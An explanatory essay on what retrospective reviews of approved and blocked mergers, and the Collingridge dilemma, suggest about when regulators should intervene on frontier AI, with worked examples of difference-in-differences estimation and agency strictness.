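# Lessons from retrospective merger reviews for timing interventions on frontier AI

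## Merger approval, frontier AI and the problem of acting too early or too late

Merger control is the part of competition law under which a public authority decides whether companies may combine. In most countries the authority decides before the deal closes, so it has to forecast how the merger will affect prices, quality and choice. Nobody can check the forecast until the companies have operated as one for some time.

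In January 2010 the US Justice Department let Ticketmaster, the world's largest ticket seller, merge with Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, on condition that Ticketmaster license its software to a rival and sell a smaller ticketing company. The department predicted that these two steps would replace the competitive pressure lost in the merger. Fourteen years later the Justice Department (2024) sued the merged company as an illegal monopolist and asked for a break-up. It settled in March 2026, days into the trial, on terms that keep the two businesses together and still need a judge's approval. Most of the states that had joined the suit continued without the department, and in April the jury found that Ticketmaster had overcharged buyers in 22 states by $1.72 a ticket (Neumeister, 2026, *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO*). The jury judged the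 company's conduct, not whether the 2010 approval was sound. The two businesses are still one company almost seventeen years after that approval, and a second trial, on whether to split them, could begin in February 2027, with appeals running into 2028 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*).

### How merger review works

In the United States, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share responsibility for merger review. Companies planning a deal above a set size must notify both agencies and then wait, usually 30 days, while one of them does an initial review. Most deals pass at this point. If the agency suspects a problem, it demands documents and data, and the companies cannot close the deal until they have handed these over and a second waiting period has ended.

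The agency can then let the deal go ahead by taking no action, ask a court to block it, or approve it with a remedy, meaning a change that it imposes on the merger. Structural remedies make the companies sell assets, while behavioural remedies bind them to promises about their conduct. The Ticketmaster approval included both. Ticketmaster had to sell Paciolan, the smaller ticketing company, within 60 days. The merged firm also had to promise not to retaliate against venues that chose another ticket seller, and to let departing clients take their sales data with them. Formally, the department and 17 states sued to block the merger, and on the same day they filed a proposed settlement containing the conditions. The public then had 60 days to comment before a judge decided whether the settlement served the public interest.

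A remedy requires a second forecast. The department had to predict the merger's effect on ticketing without a remedy, and then its effect once the buyer of Paciolan and the concert promoter AEG, which held the software licence, had entered the market as rivals. AEG had up to five years to buy the software, write its own or find another partner, so the second forecast depended on a decision AEG had not yet made.

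Two features of the American system affect the timing of intervention. An agency that clears a deal by taking no action can still bring a case later. Deals below the size threshold need no notification, although they can also do harm. Legislators could catch more harmful deals by lowering the threshold, but the agency and the companies would then spend time and money on many more reviews of harmless ones.

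### Why the United States moved review before closing

Until 1976, American authorities mostly examined mergers after they had happened. The government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, long after the company had finished buying its competitors. The chemical company du Pont bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The Justice Department sued over the purchase in 1949, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in 1957.

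The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 created the duty to notify the authorities of a merger and wait before completing it. According to a ProMarket essay on the Act's legislative history, legislators had concluded that authorities could not restore competition once two firms had combined, a difficulty that lawyers call "unscrambling the eggs". A merged company closes plants, moves staff, drops products and pools its customer lists. A court can order it to sell a division, but the independent rival is gone, and somebody has to build a new one.

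The Act had a second, less often mentioned purpose. Thomas Kauper, who then headed the Antitrust Division, told the Senate that notification would also help business, because firms could reorganise after a purchase with much more confidence that nobody would undo it. The ProMarket essay develops this into an argument against late review. Suppose a small firm is good at inventing products but bad at selling them in volume, and it sells an invention to a large firm with the opposite strengths. If the large firm spends heavily on the invention and a court later orders the two firms apart, the large firm has paid to create its own competitor. A firm that foresees this may not buy, and the small firm, with nobody to sell to, may never build the product. The strength of the argument depends on how many mergers are of this useful kind. The essay concedes that somebody who thinks most mergers do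 harm would count the lost deals as a gain.

In regulatory terms, Congress moved from ex post to ex ante control. Ex ante regulation applies before an activity starts, through approval, licensing or required testing. For example, a company must run clinical trials and win approval before it may sell a new drug. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte et al., 2025) recounts that the United States wrote its strict trial rules after thalidomide, a drug that caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. Ex post regulation applies after the effects appear, through lawsuits, fines, recalls or break-ups. A manufacturer can sell a toaster without prior approval, but if the toasters start fires, a safety agency orders a recall.

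Few fields rely only on ex ante or only on ex post intervention. American merger law is mainly ex ante, but the government's 2024 case against Live Nation was ex post. So was the FTC's December 2020 suit over Facebook's purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram, the latter of which the FTC had let through in 2012.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who has to allow or stop something on incomplete information can make two kinds of mistake, false alarms (type I errors) and misses (type II errors).

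| | The activity would have been harmless or beneficial | The activity would have been harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator stops it** | False alarm (type I error): a wrongly blocked merger | Correct decision |
| **The regulator allows it** | Correct decision | Miss (type II error): a wrongly approved merger |

If the department was wrong to approve the Ticketmaster merger in 2010, that was a miss. Blocking a deal like the one in the ProMarket example, where the buyer would have turned a good invention into a widely sold product, would have been a false alarm.

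A regulator who becomes stricter without learning anything new has fewer misses but more false alarms. Only better information reduces both, and information usually improves with time, which is the reason to wait. But if the activity turns out to be harmful, people suffer the harm while the regulator waits, and the activity then has to be undone. Recalling a toaster is easy, but undoing a merger can take years of litigation with an uncertain result. In general, the harder an activity is to undo, the stronger the case for deciding early, even on a poor forecast.

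### Frontier AI and capability thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year is ordinary soon afterwards. Lawmakers have begun to use the category. California's SB 53, for instance, places obligations on developers of frontier models.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, that triggers set safeguards or restrictions once the model reaches it or its developer expects it to. Such a threshold falls between ex ante and ex post control. It is ex ante relative to the harm, since the restriction applies before anyone has used the model to hurt people, but it comes late in the technology's development, since developers may build freely until the ability appears or comes close.

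A regulator who restricts a model before release has to rely on tests and forecasts of harm, and may block something useful. If the regulator waits until the harm occurs, millions of people and many companies may already depend on the model, or copies of it may have spread too widely to recall.

### The Collingridge dilemma

This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know that the effects exist or will exist, and must be able to change the technology to prevent them. These two conditions seldom hold together. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

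Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen their effects on air quality or the way people live. Later generations could see these effects but found the car very hard to change. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies and habits adapt to the first one, so that changing it means changing all of them.

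The legal article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why people learn about a technology's harms so late. An early technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, which also makes the harms difficult to remove. Similarly, a merger's price effects appear once the two firms act as one, and by then the firms are hard to separate. In 1976 Congress chose to act on mergers early, when control is easy but little is known about the effects.

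### Collingridge's own answer

Most people who cite Collingridge discuss only the dilemma, although most of his book's argument is about how to respond to it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) reviewed how writers on responsible innovation use the book and found many citations but little engagement with its argument.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Standard decision theory deals with choices under risk, where the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and assign probabilities to them. Early choices about a technology are made under ignorance, where the decision-maker cannot even list all the outcomes. Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and concluded that people should stop trying to justify such decisions in advance and instead make decisions they can correct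 later.

Collingridge considered a decision easy to correct when, if it is wrong, "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and imposes only small costs, which people can remove quickly and at little expense (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). He regarded favoring such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. Economists would call the value of being able to decide later, when more is known, option value.

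Genus and Stirling explain how this works in practice. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its control cost, which is close to what reversal cost means for mergers. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, Collingridge advised preferring options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure are warning signs of inflexibility. Collingridge found these in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. A country can change course more easily with many small power stations than with a few very large ones, although the large ones may produce cheaper electricity.

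Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility is usually expensive, and that giving up the big power station means losing its cheap electricity. He also saw that competition between firms or countries narrows the range of options, because everyone races to improve the same design instead of exploring others.

A position paper by Eguiluz and colleagues defends the EU's AI Act, pointing to its regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test their systems under official supervision before putting them on the market. The authority can suspend a test if serious risks appear, so the decision to allow it is easy to reverse. Sandboxes cover only systems still in testing, though, and the harder cases come after release.

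### What the critics change

Croy raises the most damaging objection to Collingridge's advice as stated. Staying correctable costs money, and how much a developer or regulator should spend on it depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which nobody can know under real ignorance. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, no one could have priced a system for monitoring it. Croy adds that "keep your options open" is empty advice on its own, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and what matters is whether the desirable ones survive. For some urgent goals, such as a cure for AIDS, a faster and less flexible route may be the reasonable one.

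Croy drops the all-or-nothing picture and places most technologies somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. Forecasts about the electric car in 1990, for example, could draw on decades of experience with the petrol car. A society that knows very little should pursue varied options, make sure some are easy to correct, and commit itself further as forecasts improve. This seems right, but it still requires prediction, because a regulator cannot choose between acting now and waiting without at least a rough estimate of how bad a miss would be.

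*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) questions three assumptions behind the dilemma: that a technology moves in a line from early to late, that the knowledge that counts is factual prediction of consequences, and that control comes from outside, for example from a government. Liebert and Schmidt argue that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so that outsiders can examine its aims and potential long before anybody can measure its effects, and that researchers themselves can steer it. They also warn that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously could stop the development of new technologies altogether, which would be a policy of endless false alarms in the terms of the table above.

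The article's criticism that Collingridge never defined "early" and "late" is a minor point there, but it may be the most useful one for a regulator. A law has to name an event that triggers action, rather than just tell an official to act early. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act ties review to the notification of a deal above a certain size. A capability threshold is meant to do the same for AI, with a measured or expected ability as the event.

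Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge and see different weaknesses. Small, reversible steps fit badly with problems that need fast, large-scale change, such as climate change. They suggest that many small steps can add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains. They also object that Collingridge never explained who counts as affected by a decision or how those people would gain any influence over it, and that the word "control" suggests someone operating a machine. The objection about affected people matters for counting errors. False alarms mainly harm developers and would-be users, while misses harm whoever suffers the damage, so the balance between them depends partly on who takes part in the decision. Merger law gives outsiders a modest role through the public comment period on settlements.

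Genus and Stirling draw another idea from Collingridge that partly answers Croy's objection. To avoid big mistakes with a new technology, a society may not need foreknowledge of that technology if it knows how a class of similar decisions turned out. Competition economists have built up this kind of knowledge through merger retrospectives, which measure how a completed merger affected prices, output or quality compared with what would have happened without it.

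## How to judge whether a past approval was a mistake

What a merger caused is harder to establish than what happened after it. Ticketmaster, for example, was already the largest ticket seller before it merged with Live Nation, and might have overcharged buyers even without the merger. Blaming the 2010 approval would require estimating what tickets would have cost had the companies stayed separate. Economists call this unobserved alternative the counterfactual. Hosken (2018) writes in *Ex post reviews* that a credible estimate of it is typically the most important and most difficult part of a retrospective. One difficulty is that firms choose when to merge and with whom, and whatever prompted the choice, such as falling demand, may also have moved prices.

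### Choosing the merger, the price and the dates

An economist picks a merger with data from before and after the deal, then chooses an outcome to measure, usually price. Most products have more than one price, and *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2009) uses the merger of Marathon's and Ashland's oil refining businesses to show that the choice of price can decide the verdict. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that a published wholesale price of gasoline had risen. Taylor and Hosken confirmed the wholesale increase but found no evidence that drivers paid more at the pump. Hospital prices are also hard to compare over time, because a hospital that starts treating sicker patients will charge more per patient even if it hasn't raised any of its prices.

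The economist must also decide which months count as "before" and "after". Merging banks and airlines have raised prices before their deals closed, so counting the last months before closing as "before" can make the effect look too small. Hospitals negotiate prices with insurers for fixed periods, so the merger's effect appears only as the contracts come up for renewal. For these reasons, researchers often leave out the months around the closing date. They also have to choose an end date, because the longer they wait, the more unrelated events affect prices. *What can merger retrospectives tell us?* (Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Havell, 2016), a review of European retrospectives, found that a large share measured prices within a year of the merger. That is probably too soon to see whether higher prices attract new competitors, who then bring them down again.

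### Building the comparison

The simplest method, comparing prices before and after a merger, can be badly misleading. Ashenfelter and colleagues imagine that two large gasoline refiners in the American Midwest merged on January 1, 2008. Gasoline there cost about $3.03 a gallon the week before, $4.03 six months later and $1.57 at the end of the year, while crude oil went from $96 a barrel to $140 and then to $39. Someone who looked only at gasoline prices would wrongly conclude that the merged firm first exploited its customers and then became so efficient that it halved its price.

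One solution is to measure everything else that affects the price and remove its influence statistically. Chouinard and Perloff did this for gasoline across US states, accounting for factors such as crude oil prices, taxes, weather, income and refinery outages. However, if the economist overlooks something that changed at about the time of the merger, the estimated effect of the merger will include that change's effect on prices.

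The more common solution is difference-in-differences. The economist finds products or places that face similar costs and demand but that the merger did not touch, and subtracts their price change from that of the merged firms. For airline mergers, Kim and Singal compared routes that lost a competitor in a merger with routes that started with the same number and lost none. Fuel and wage costs should affect both kinds of route alike. Ashenfelter and Hosken could not compare places this way for motor oil and breakfast syrup, because companies sell those brands across the whole country. They used supermarkets' own brands as the comparison instead, since these have nearly the same production costs as the national brands, apart from advertising.

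A good comparison product is hard to find because it has to be similar enough to the merged firms' products to have the same costs, but not so similar that it competes with them and is affected by the merger.

### A worked example

Suppose that the two leading jam makers merge, and that over the next two years the price of their jam rises from $4.00 to $4.32, or 8%. Supermarkets' own jam goes from $2.00 to $2.06, or 3%, because sugar has become more expensive. The calculation treats each price change as a sum:

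- merged firms' price change = common changes + effect of the merger
- comparison price change = common changes

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the changes common to both, including any the economist never identified. Here, the estimated effect is 8 minus 3, or 5 percentage points. Without the merger, the leading brands would have cost about $4.12, so the merger cost shoppers 20 cents a jar.

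The estimate depends on the assumption that the merger left the price of the supermarkets' jam alone. But as the leading brands become more expensive, some shoppers switch to the supermarkets' jam, and the supermarkets can then charge a little more for it. Suppose that this accounts for 1 point of the 3% increase:

| | Merger left comparison prices alone | Merger raised comparison prices by 1 point |
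|---|---|---|
| Merged firms' price change | 8% | 8% |
| Comparison price change without the merger | 3% | 2% |
| True effect of the merger | 5 points | 6 points |
| Difference-in-differences estimate | 5 points | 5 points |

The true effect is then 6 points, or 24 cents a jar, but the economist still estimates 5. Ashenfelter and colleagues note that in the standard model of price competition, rivals respond to a price increase by raising their own prices, so this bias makes a harmful merger look less harmful and an estimate of 5 points would be a lower bound.

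Because of this bias, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) did not use rivals' prices as a comparison in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, their study of US packaged goods. They instead compared cities where the merging firms sold a lot with cities where they sold almost nothing, but found problems with that too. A rival that sets one price for a whole region may raise it in both groups of cities. If the merger cuts the firms' costs nationwide, prices may fall in both groups, and the comparison then leaves that saving out of the estimate.

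### Testing the estimate

The usual check is whether the prices of the leading jams and the supermarkets' jam moved together before the merger. If the leading jams' prices were already rising faster, the gap afterwards may only continue that trend. In their main method, Bhattacharya and colleagues projected each brand's price from its trend over the 24 months before the merger, allowing for season and city, and measured how far actual prices departed from the projection over the next 24 months. They found no remaining pattern in the months before the merger, and prices began to move soon after it closed. Some other event, such as the expected arrival of a new competitor, could still have caused both the merger and the price change, but it would have had to coincide with the closing date in merger after merger.

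Another check is to repeat the calculation with a different comparison group. In the version of their study published in 2026, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated average price effects ranging from a 0.6% fall to a 1.0% rise, depending on the method. So the choice between reasonable methods can determine whether a small average effect is positive or negative. A large price increase after a single merger is much better evidence of harm if it holds up across several comparisons.

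### Two meanings of "mistake"

An estimate that a merger raised prices by 5 points shows that the approval had a bad outcome, but not that the authority decided badly. An authority might reasonably approve the jam merger because a foreign company has bought land, obtained permits and signed contracts for a new jam factory, only for the factory to burn down and prices to rise. Another authority might ignore company documents describing a planned price increase, and an unexpected new competitor might then keep prices from rising. That approval would be unreasonable, but an economist who looked only at prices would count it as a success.

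Even if an authority correctly expects a merger to leave prices unchanged on average, prices will rise by chance about half the time. Carlton (2009) therefore argues in *Why We Need to Measure the Effect of Merger Policy* that a study of one merger shows little about whether the decision was wise, and nothing about whether an authority is generally too lax or too strict.

To test whether an approval was reasonable, a reviewer lists the claims it rested on (for example, that a competitor would enter within two years), checks whether the evidence supported each claim when the authority decided, and then finds out whether it came true. Britain's competition authority commissioned one such review of four digital mergers that it or its predecessors had cleared, and another of four vertical mergers, which combine firms at different stages of a supply chain. The *Report on Ex Post Merger Evaluation*,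 a survey by Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, describes both. The reviewers of the vertical mergers agreed with two of the clearances. For the other two, Heineken's purchase of the pub company Punch and Mastercard's of the payments company Vocalink, they found the markets more complicated than the authority had assumed but did not conclude that it had made a mistake. New Zealand's Commerce Commission has checked whether the developments it expected happened and, if not, why, according to Duso and Ormosi (2015), in *Capacity Building Workshop on the Ex-Post Evaluation of Competition Authorities' Enforcement Decisions*.

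The reviewer has to decide what counts as available evidence. An authority can make a sensible decision on the documents it has after failing to request the ones that mattered, so a fair test also includes evidence it could have obtained in the time allowed. Reviewers also know how the merger turned out, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were. As a safeguard that takes little work, Carlton proposes that the agency fill in a data sheet at the end of each investigation with its predictions about prices, new competitors and products. A reviewer could then compare the outcome with those predictions rather than with what staff remember expecting.

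Counting every merger decision that looks wrong on price can give a very different total from counting only genuine errors. Mariuzzo and colleagues compared price estimates for European mergers with the authorities' decisions, and about half of the decisions looked potentially wrong. On closer examination, they considered only a small number likely to be genuine errors. In the other cases, the authority had given priority to effects other than price, relied on faulty evidence, or been unlucky.

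Faulty evidence deserves more attention than this sorting gives it, because one flawed method can spoil many decisions that each look reasonable. In the late 1990s, the US agencies lost seven hospital merger cases in a row. The FTC then studied hospital mergers that had gone ahead and found that the Elzinga-Hogarty test, which uses patients' travel to define a hospital's market, had drawn the markets too broadly. Merging hospitals therefore appeared to face more competition than they did. Duso and Ormosi credit these studies with helping the FTC win later cases. Reviewing the decisions one at a time would not have exposed the error, because a judge who applied an accepted test correctly had acted reasonably.

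### Which mergers economists can study

A merger appears in a retrospective study only if the firms proposed it, the authority allowed it (or failed to stop it in court) and a researcher chose to study it. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that each of these steps can distort the sample. Firms do not propose deals that they expect an authority to reject. Authorities block some of the worst proposals or approve them only with remedies. Researchers then favor mergers with accessible data, press coverage and a good chance of publication. In 2009, Ashenfelter and colleagues counted about twenty published retrospectives, most of them on airlines, banking, hospitals and petroleum, which have public price data.

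Researchers can avoid the distortion that comes from picking only interesting mergers to study. Bhattacharya and colleagues did so by studying every packaged-goods merger above $280 million in which the firms' products competed. They could not correct for the absence of deals that firms never proposed or that authorities stopped.

A sound estimate of a merger's effect in some markets may not apply to others. *Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers* (2025) explains that difference-in-differences measures the effect in the markets that the merger touched, and is unsuitable for estimating the effect across a broader set of markets. For example, an airline merger that raised fares by 5% on routes that both airlines flew might have had a quite different effect on other routes.

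### Why the average says little about strictness

Carlton showed that an authority isn't necessarily about strict enough just because the average merger it approves leaves prices unchanged. That average mixes the few close calls with deals that no authority would have stopped.

Suppose an authority forecasts perfectly and receives six merger proposals, which would change prices by −8%, −4%, −1%, +2%, +5% and +9%. It blocks only the last. The five approved mergers lower prices by 1.2% on average, but two of them harm customers. To learn how strict the authority is, one has to look at the marginal deal, the most harmful one it was willing to approve, which here raised prices by 5%.

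Real authorities make forecasting errors, which can make the average misleading in the opposite direction. In Carlton's example, products start at a price of $100. Half of all proposed mergers would lower the price by $5 and half would raise it by $10. The authority's forecasts are correct on average, but each one is equally likely to be $11 too high or $11 too low. The authority approves a merger whenever it forecasts no price increase.

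A merger that would lower the price by $5 gets a forecast of −$16 or +$6, so it passes half the time. A merger that would raise the price by $10 gets a forecast of −$1 or +$21, so it also passes half the time. The approved mergers therefore raise prices by $2.50 on average, even though the authority has no bias towards approval. The numbers are artificial, since an authority that knew its errors were always exactly $11 could work out the true effect from each forecast. But the mechanism is general, because the harmful mergers that get approved are those whose price effects the authority happened to underestimate.

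Carlton's remedy is to compare each outcome with the agency's recorded forecast, but this comparison can also mislead. In his example, every approved merger turns out $11 worse than forecast because the agency approves the mergers it is too optimistic about, so a neutral agency looks lax. The bias is reversed for mergers that the agency challenged in court and lost. If the court judges correctly, the mergers it allows over the agency's objection lower the price by $5. The agency had forecast a $6 rise for these mergers, so it was $11 too pessimistic. Approved mergers therefore give a lower bound on how strict the agency is, and lost court cases give an upper bound.

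Bhattacharya and colleagues modeled an agency that sees a noisy signal of a merger's price effect and intervenes when it expects an increase above some threshold. From the agencies' decisions and the measured price changes, they estimated that the agencies act as if this threshold lies between 4.8% and 6.3%. The estimate depends on how well the model describes agencies' decisions, but it indicates how strict the agencies are, which the average price effect does not.

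### What prices leave out

A merged firm may charge more because it has improved its product, and its customers may be better off. A price comparison would still count that merger as harmful. It would also miss any harm from a merged firm that holds its prices steady but drops products or spends less on research.

Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl (2026), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation*, propose using revenue to judge whether a merger helped customers. They show that, under certain assumptions about demand, customers gain from a merger exactly when the merging firms' combined revenue is higher than it would have been without the deal. Customers have a fixed amount to divide between the firms in the market and everything else. The merger does not change what rivals offer, so if customers are better off, the merged firm must be giving them better value, and they will spend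 more with it. Revenue reflects quality as well as price, and the data come from ordinary company accounts, which made it possible to assess 152 approved European mergers.

The method depends heavily on its assumption about demand. If customers have few alternatives, as with a vital medicine, a firm can raise its price, lose hardly any sales and earn more revenue while its customers are worse off. Revenue also cannot reveal an invention that the firms would have made if they had stayed separate. Duso and Ormosi report that an evaluation of two British merger decisions recommended that the authority find ways to collect more information from companies after a merger, especially on matters other than price. Harm to innovation also appears slowly, so a review one or two years after closing will tend to miss it.

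### Why wrongly blocked mergers are hard to find

If an authority wrongly approves a merger, economists can use difference-in-differences to compare the merged firm's prices with an estimate of what they would have been without the merger. This method doesn't work if the authority wrongly blocks a merger, or if the firms give up after it objects, because there is no merged firm to observe. Economists then have to estimate what would have happened with the merger.

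Economists estimate the effects of blocked mergers with simulations, which use data on customers' choices and firms' costs to calculate the prices the combined firm would have charged. Of the 29 price estimates that Mariuzzo and colleagues collected, only two concerned blocked mergers, and both came from simulations. A simulation is a forecast like the one an authority makes before it blocks a deal, so it is a weak check on that forecast. When Peters compared simulations with the measured results of six airline mergers, the predictions were off by ten percentage points on average, and the merger with the largest predicted price increase had the smallest actual increase.

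A few kinds of cases provide real evidence. When an agency challenged a merger in court and lost, the merger went ahead, so economists can check whether the predicted harm occurred. Such cases are rare, and they overrepresent mergers on which the agency was too strict. Britain does not require firms to notify mergers in advance, so a merged firm there sometimes operates for a while before the authority imposes a remedy. Economists can use that period to estimate what the merger would have done without the remedy.

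Occasionally, stopping a merger is followed by a visible failure. The Biden administration opposed JetBlue's purchase of Spirit Airlines, and Spirit later collapsed. Jamison (2026), in *With Spirit's Mugging, Antitrust Imagined An Economy That Didn't Exist*, blames the government for the loss of 17,000 jobs. He may be right, but nobody knows how many of those jobs JetBlue would have kept, what it would have charged on Spirit's routes, or whether the combined airline would have survived. Most mergers stopped by mistake attract less attention, because the firms carry on separately and nobody notices the savings or the product that the merger would have brought.

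The scarcity of documented false alarms is poor evidence that they are rare, because nobody can observe what a blocked merger would have done. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that American agencies seldom block mergers that would lower prices, but they had to rely on a model to predict the effects of the blocked deals. This problem also complicates Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply. Blocking a merger is easy to reverse in principle, since the firms can propose it again, but nobody may ever learn that it was a mistake. Approving a merger is much harder to reverse, but economists can at least measure the damage.

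## How often approved mergers raised prices

The best-known estimate comes from the economist John Kwoka, whose 2015 book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* collected 60 studies of 53 American mergers and similar deals and found an average price rise of about 7%. Economists have since measured the price effects of nearly every large merger in some industries, including mergers that had attracted no attention, and found averages close to zero. But those averages combine many mergers that raised prices substantially with many that lowered them.

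### Kwoka's collection and the FTC economists' reply

Kwoka reduced each study to one number, either its preferred estimate or the mean of several, and averaged the results. For 23 mergers he could also compare the agency's decision with the price change. According to Mariuzzo and colleagues, who later applied his method to Europe, he found that prices often rose even when the agency had imposed a remedy. The agencies had attached stronger remedies to the more worrying mergers, so Kwoka thought they could recognize problematic mergers. He thought the remedies failed, especially the non-structural ones.

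Kwoka concluded that the agencies were too tolerant, that remedies did little to prevent harm, and that enforcement had become laxer over time. In 2018 two FTC economists, Vita and Osinski, disputed his conclusions in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, though they welcomed his effort to bring the studies together. Abbott agreed with them in *FTC Economists’ Paper Discredits Claims of Inappropriately “Weak” Merger Enforcement*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and called Kwoka's research "fatally flawed". Vita and Osinski worked for an agency that Kwoka had criticized, and Abbott was arguing against people who wanted tougher enforcement, but Kwoka's collection of studies does have real weaknesses.

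There are only twenty-three mergers, so sorting them by type of remedy leaves a handful in each group. Simple averages also give a rough estimate the same weight as a precise one. More seriously, researchers tend to pick the mergers that the agencies found most difficult, as Kwoka acknowledged, so his 7% may describe close cases rather than approved mergers in general. Trends over time are even harder to establish, because a change in which mergers researchers pick would look the same as a change in enforcement.

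For *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices* (2010), Ashenfelter and Hosken deliberately chose five close calls, consumer-goods mergers that public records suggested were the most likely to cause problems. Four raised prices to some extent and the fifth had little effect. Ashenfelter and Hosken treated the result as an upper limit on what completed mergers do to prices. In a December 2023 draft of their study, Bhattacharya and colleagues suggested reading Kwoka's 7% similarly, as roughly the effect of a merger that the agencies only just allowed.

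Malcolm Coate tried to correct for the selection in 2014. As Mariuzzo and colleagues describe it, he estimated how likely the FTC was to challenge each of 19 mergers that researchers had studied. Prices often rose after mergers that the FTC had been likely to challenge, and less often after those it had been unlikely to challenge. Coate took this as evidence that the policy was efficient. The pattern suggests that the FTC was worried about the right deals, but the FTC could have ranked mergers correctly and still let too many through.

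### Large consumer-goods mergers from 2006 to 2017

Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided the selection problem by studying every large American packaged-goods merger in which the firms' products competed. Their study, published in the *American Economic Review* in August 2026, covers 47 deals in 129 product markets. They counted each product separately, so a deal between two food companies that both sold canned soup and coffee counted as two mergers. The prices came from store scanner data covering more than half of all sales in US grocery and drug stores.

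The average price effect was small, between −0.6% and 1.0%, but effects varied widely across mergers. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual mergers typically were from the average, was between 4.0 and 7.5 percentage points. If the effects followed a bell curve centered on 0.2%, about one merger in nine would raise prices by more than 5% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and about one in four with 7.5 points. Some of the measured spread is statistical error, so the true shares are probably a little lower.

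The December 2023 draft has more detail, but its average price effect was higher, at 1.5%, so its figures show somewhat more harm. In a quarter of the draft's 130 mergers, prices across the market rose by at least 5.3%, and in another quarter they fell by at least 2.3%. Rivals' prices usually moved in the same direction as the merged firm's. In the quarter of mergers with the largest increases, the merged firms raised prices by 10.0% on average and their rivals raised prices by 6.9%.

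In those mergers, the merged firms' prices began to rise as soon as the deal closed, were about 10% higher five months later, and rose again after about a year. Where prices fell, they also began falling early and fell further after a year, which fits the idea that firms need time to combine their operations and save money. An authority that reviewed a merger after six months would therefore underestimate both price increases and price cuts.

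On average, the merged firms in the draft sold 7.1% less, although their own prices had not risen. They also cut the number of brands they sold nationally by 4.4%. In the mergers that reduced distribution the most, the new owner stopped supplying 38% of the shops that only the acquired company had served.

### Estimating how strict the agencies were

In the model that Bhattacharya and colleagues used to estimate the agencies' strictness, the agency begins with an expectation based on the type of merger, mainly on how concentrated the market is. It then investigates, and the evidence it gathers points to some price change, with some error. The agency combines the two:

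expected price change = w × (change the evidence points to) + (1 − w) × (starting expectation)

where w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₑ²)

Here σₚ measures how much the true effects of mergers vary around the starting expectation, and σₑ measures the typical error in the evidence. The more accurate the evidence, the closer w is to 1 and the more the agency relies on the evidence rather than its starting expectation. The agency challenges the merger if the expected price change is above its threshold.

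Nobody outside the agencies can see these expectations, so the researchers inferred them from the outcomes. If the price changes of approved mergers stopped abruptly at 6%, for example, the agency would seem to have accurate evidence and a threshold of about 6%. If large price rises were as common among approved mergers as among all proposed mergers, its evidence would seem poor. To separate strictness from accuracy, the researchers also used the size of the firms' sales. Larger sales give an agency more reason to act, but the researchers assumed that sales size does not change the percentage by which a merger raises prices. In the draft, the agencies were stricter with larger mergers.

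In one version of the draft's model, σₚ was about 6.0 points and σₑ about 4.3, so w is two-thirds. A merger that did little to concentrate its market started with an expected price rise of 0.7%, and the agencies' average threshold was about 8.5%. The evidence had to indicate a rise of 12.4% to reach that threshold, because two-thirds of 12.4 plus one-third of 0.7 is 8.5. The table applies the same estimates to two mergers at three thresholds.

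| Agency's threshold | Price rise the evidence must point to | Chance of challenging a merger that would raise prices by 10% | Chance of challenging a merger that would lower prices by 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (actual practice, according to the draft) | 12.4% | 29% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 75% | 2% |
| 0% | −0.4% | 99% | 35% |

In the first row, the agency lets through about seven in ten mergers that would raise prices by 10%, although 10% is above the threshold. It discounts alarming evidence about an ordinary-looking merger because such evidence is often partly wrong. This discounting also makes false alarms rare. The agency would challenge the merger that lowers prices by 2% only if the evidence were wrong by more than 14 percentage points.

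The published threshold of 4.8% to 6.3% is closer to the second row. The agencies therefore catch many more of the worst mergers than the first row implies, if their evidence is as good as the draft suggested.

### What a stricter threshold would change

Bhattacharya and colleagues used the model to predict the effects of a stricter policy. In the published version, a lower threshold would reduce prices and let fewer harmful mergers through. It would stop very few mergers that lower prices, but it would give the agencies much more work.

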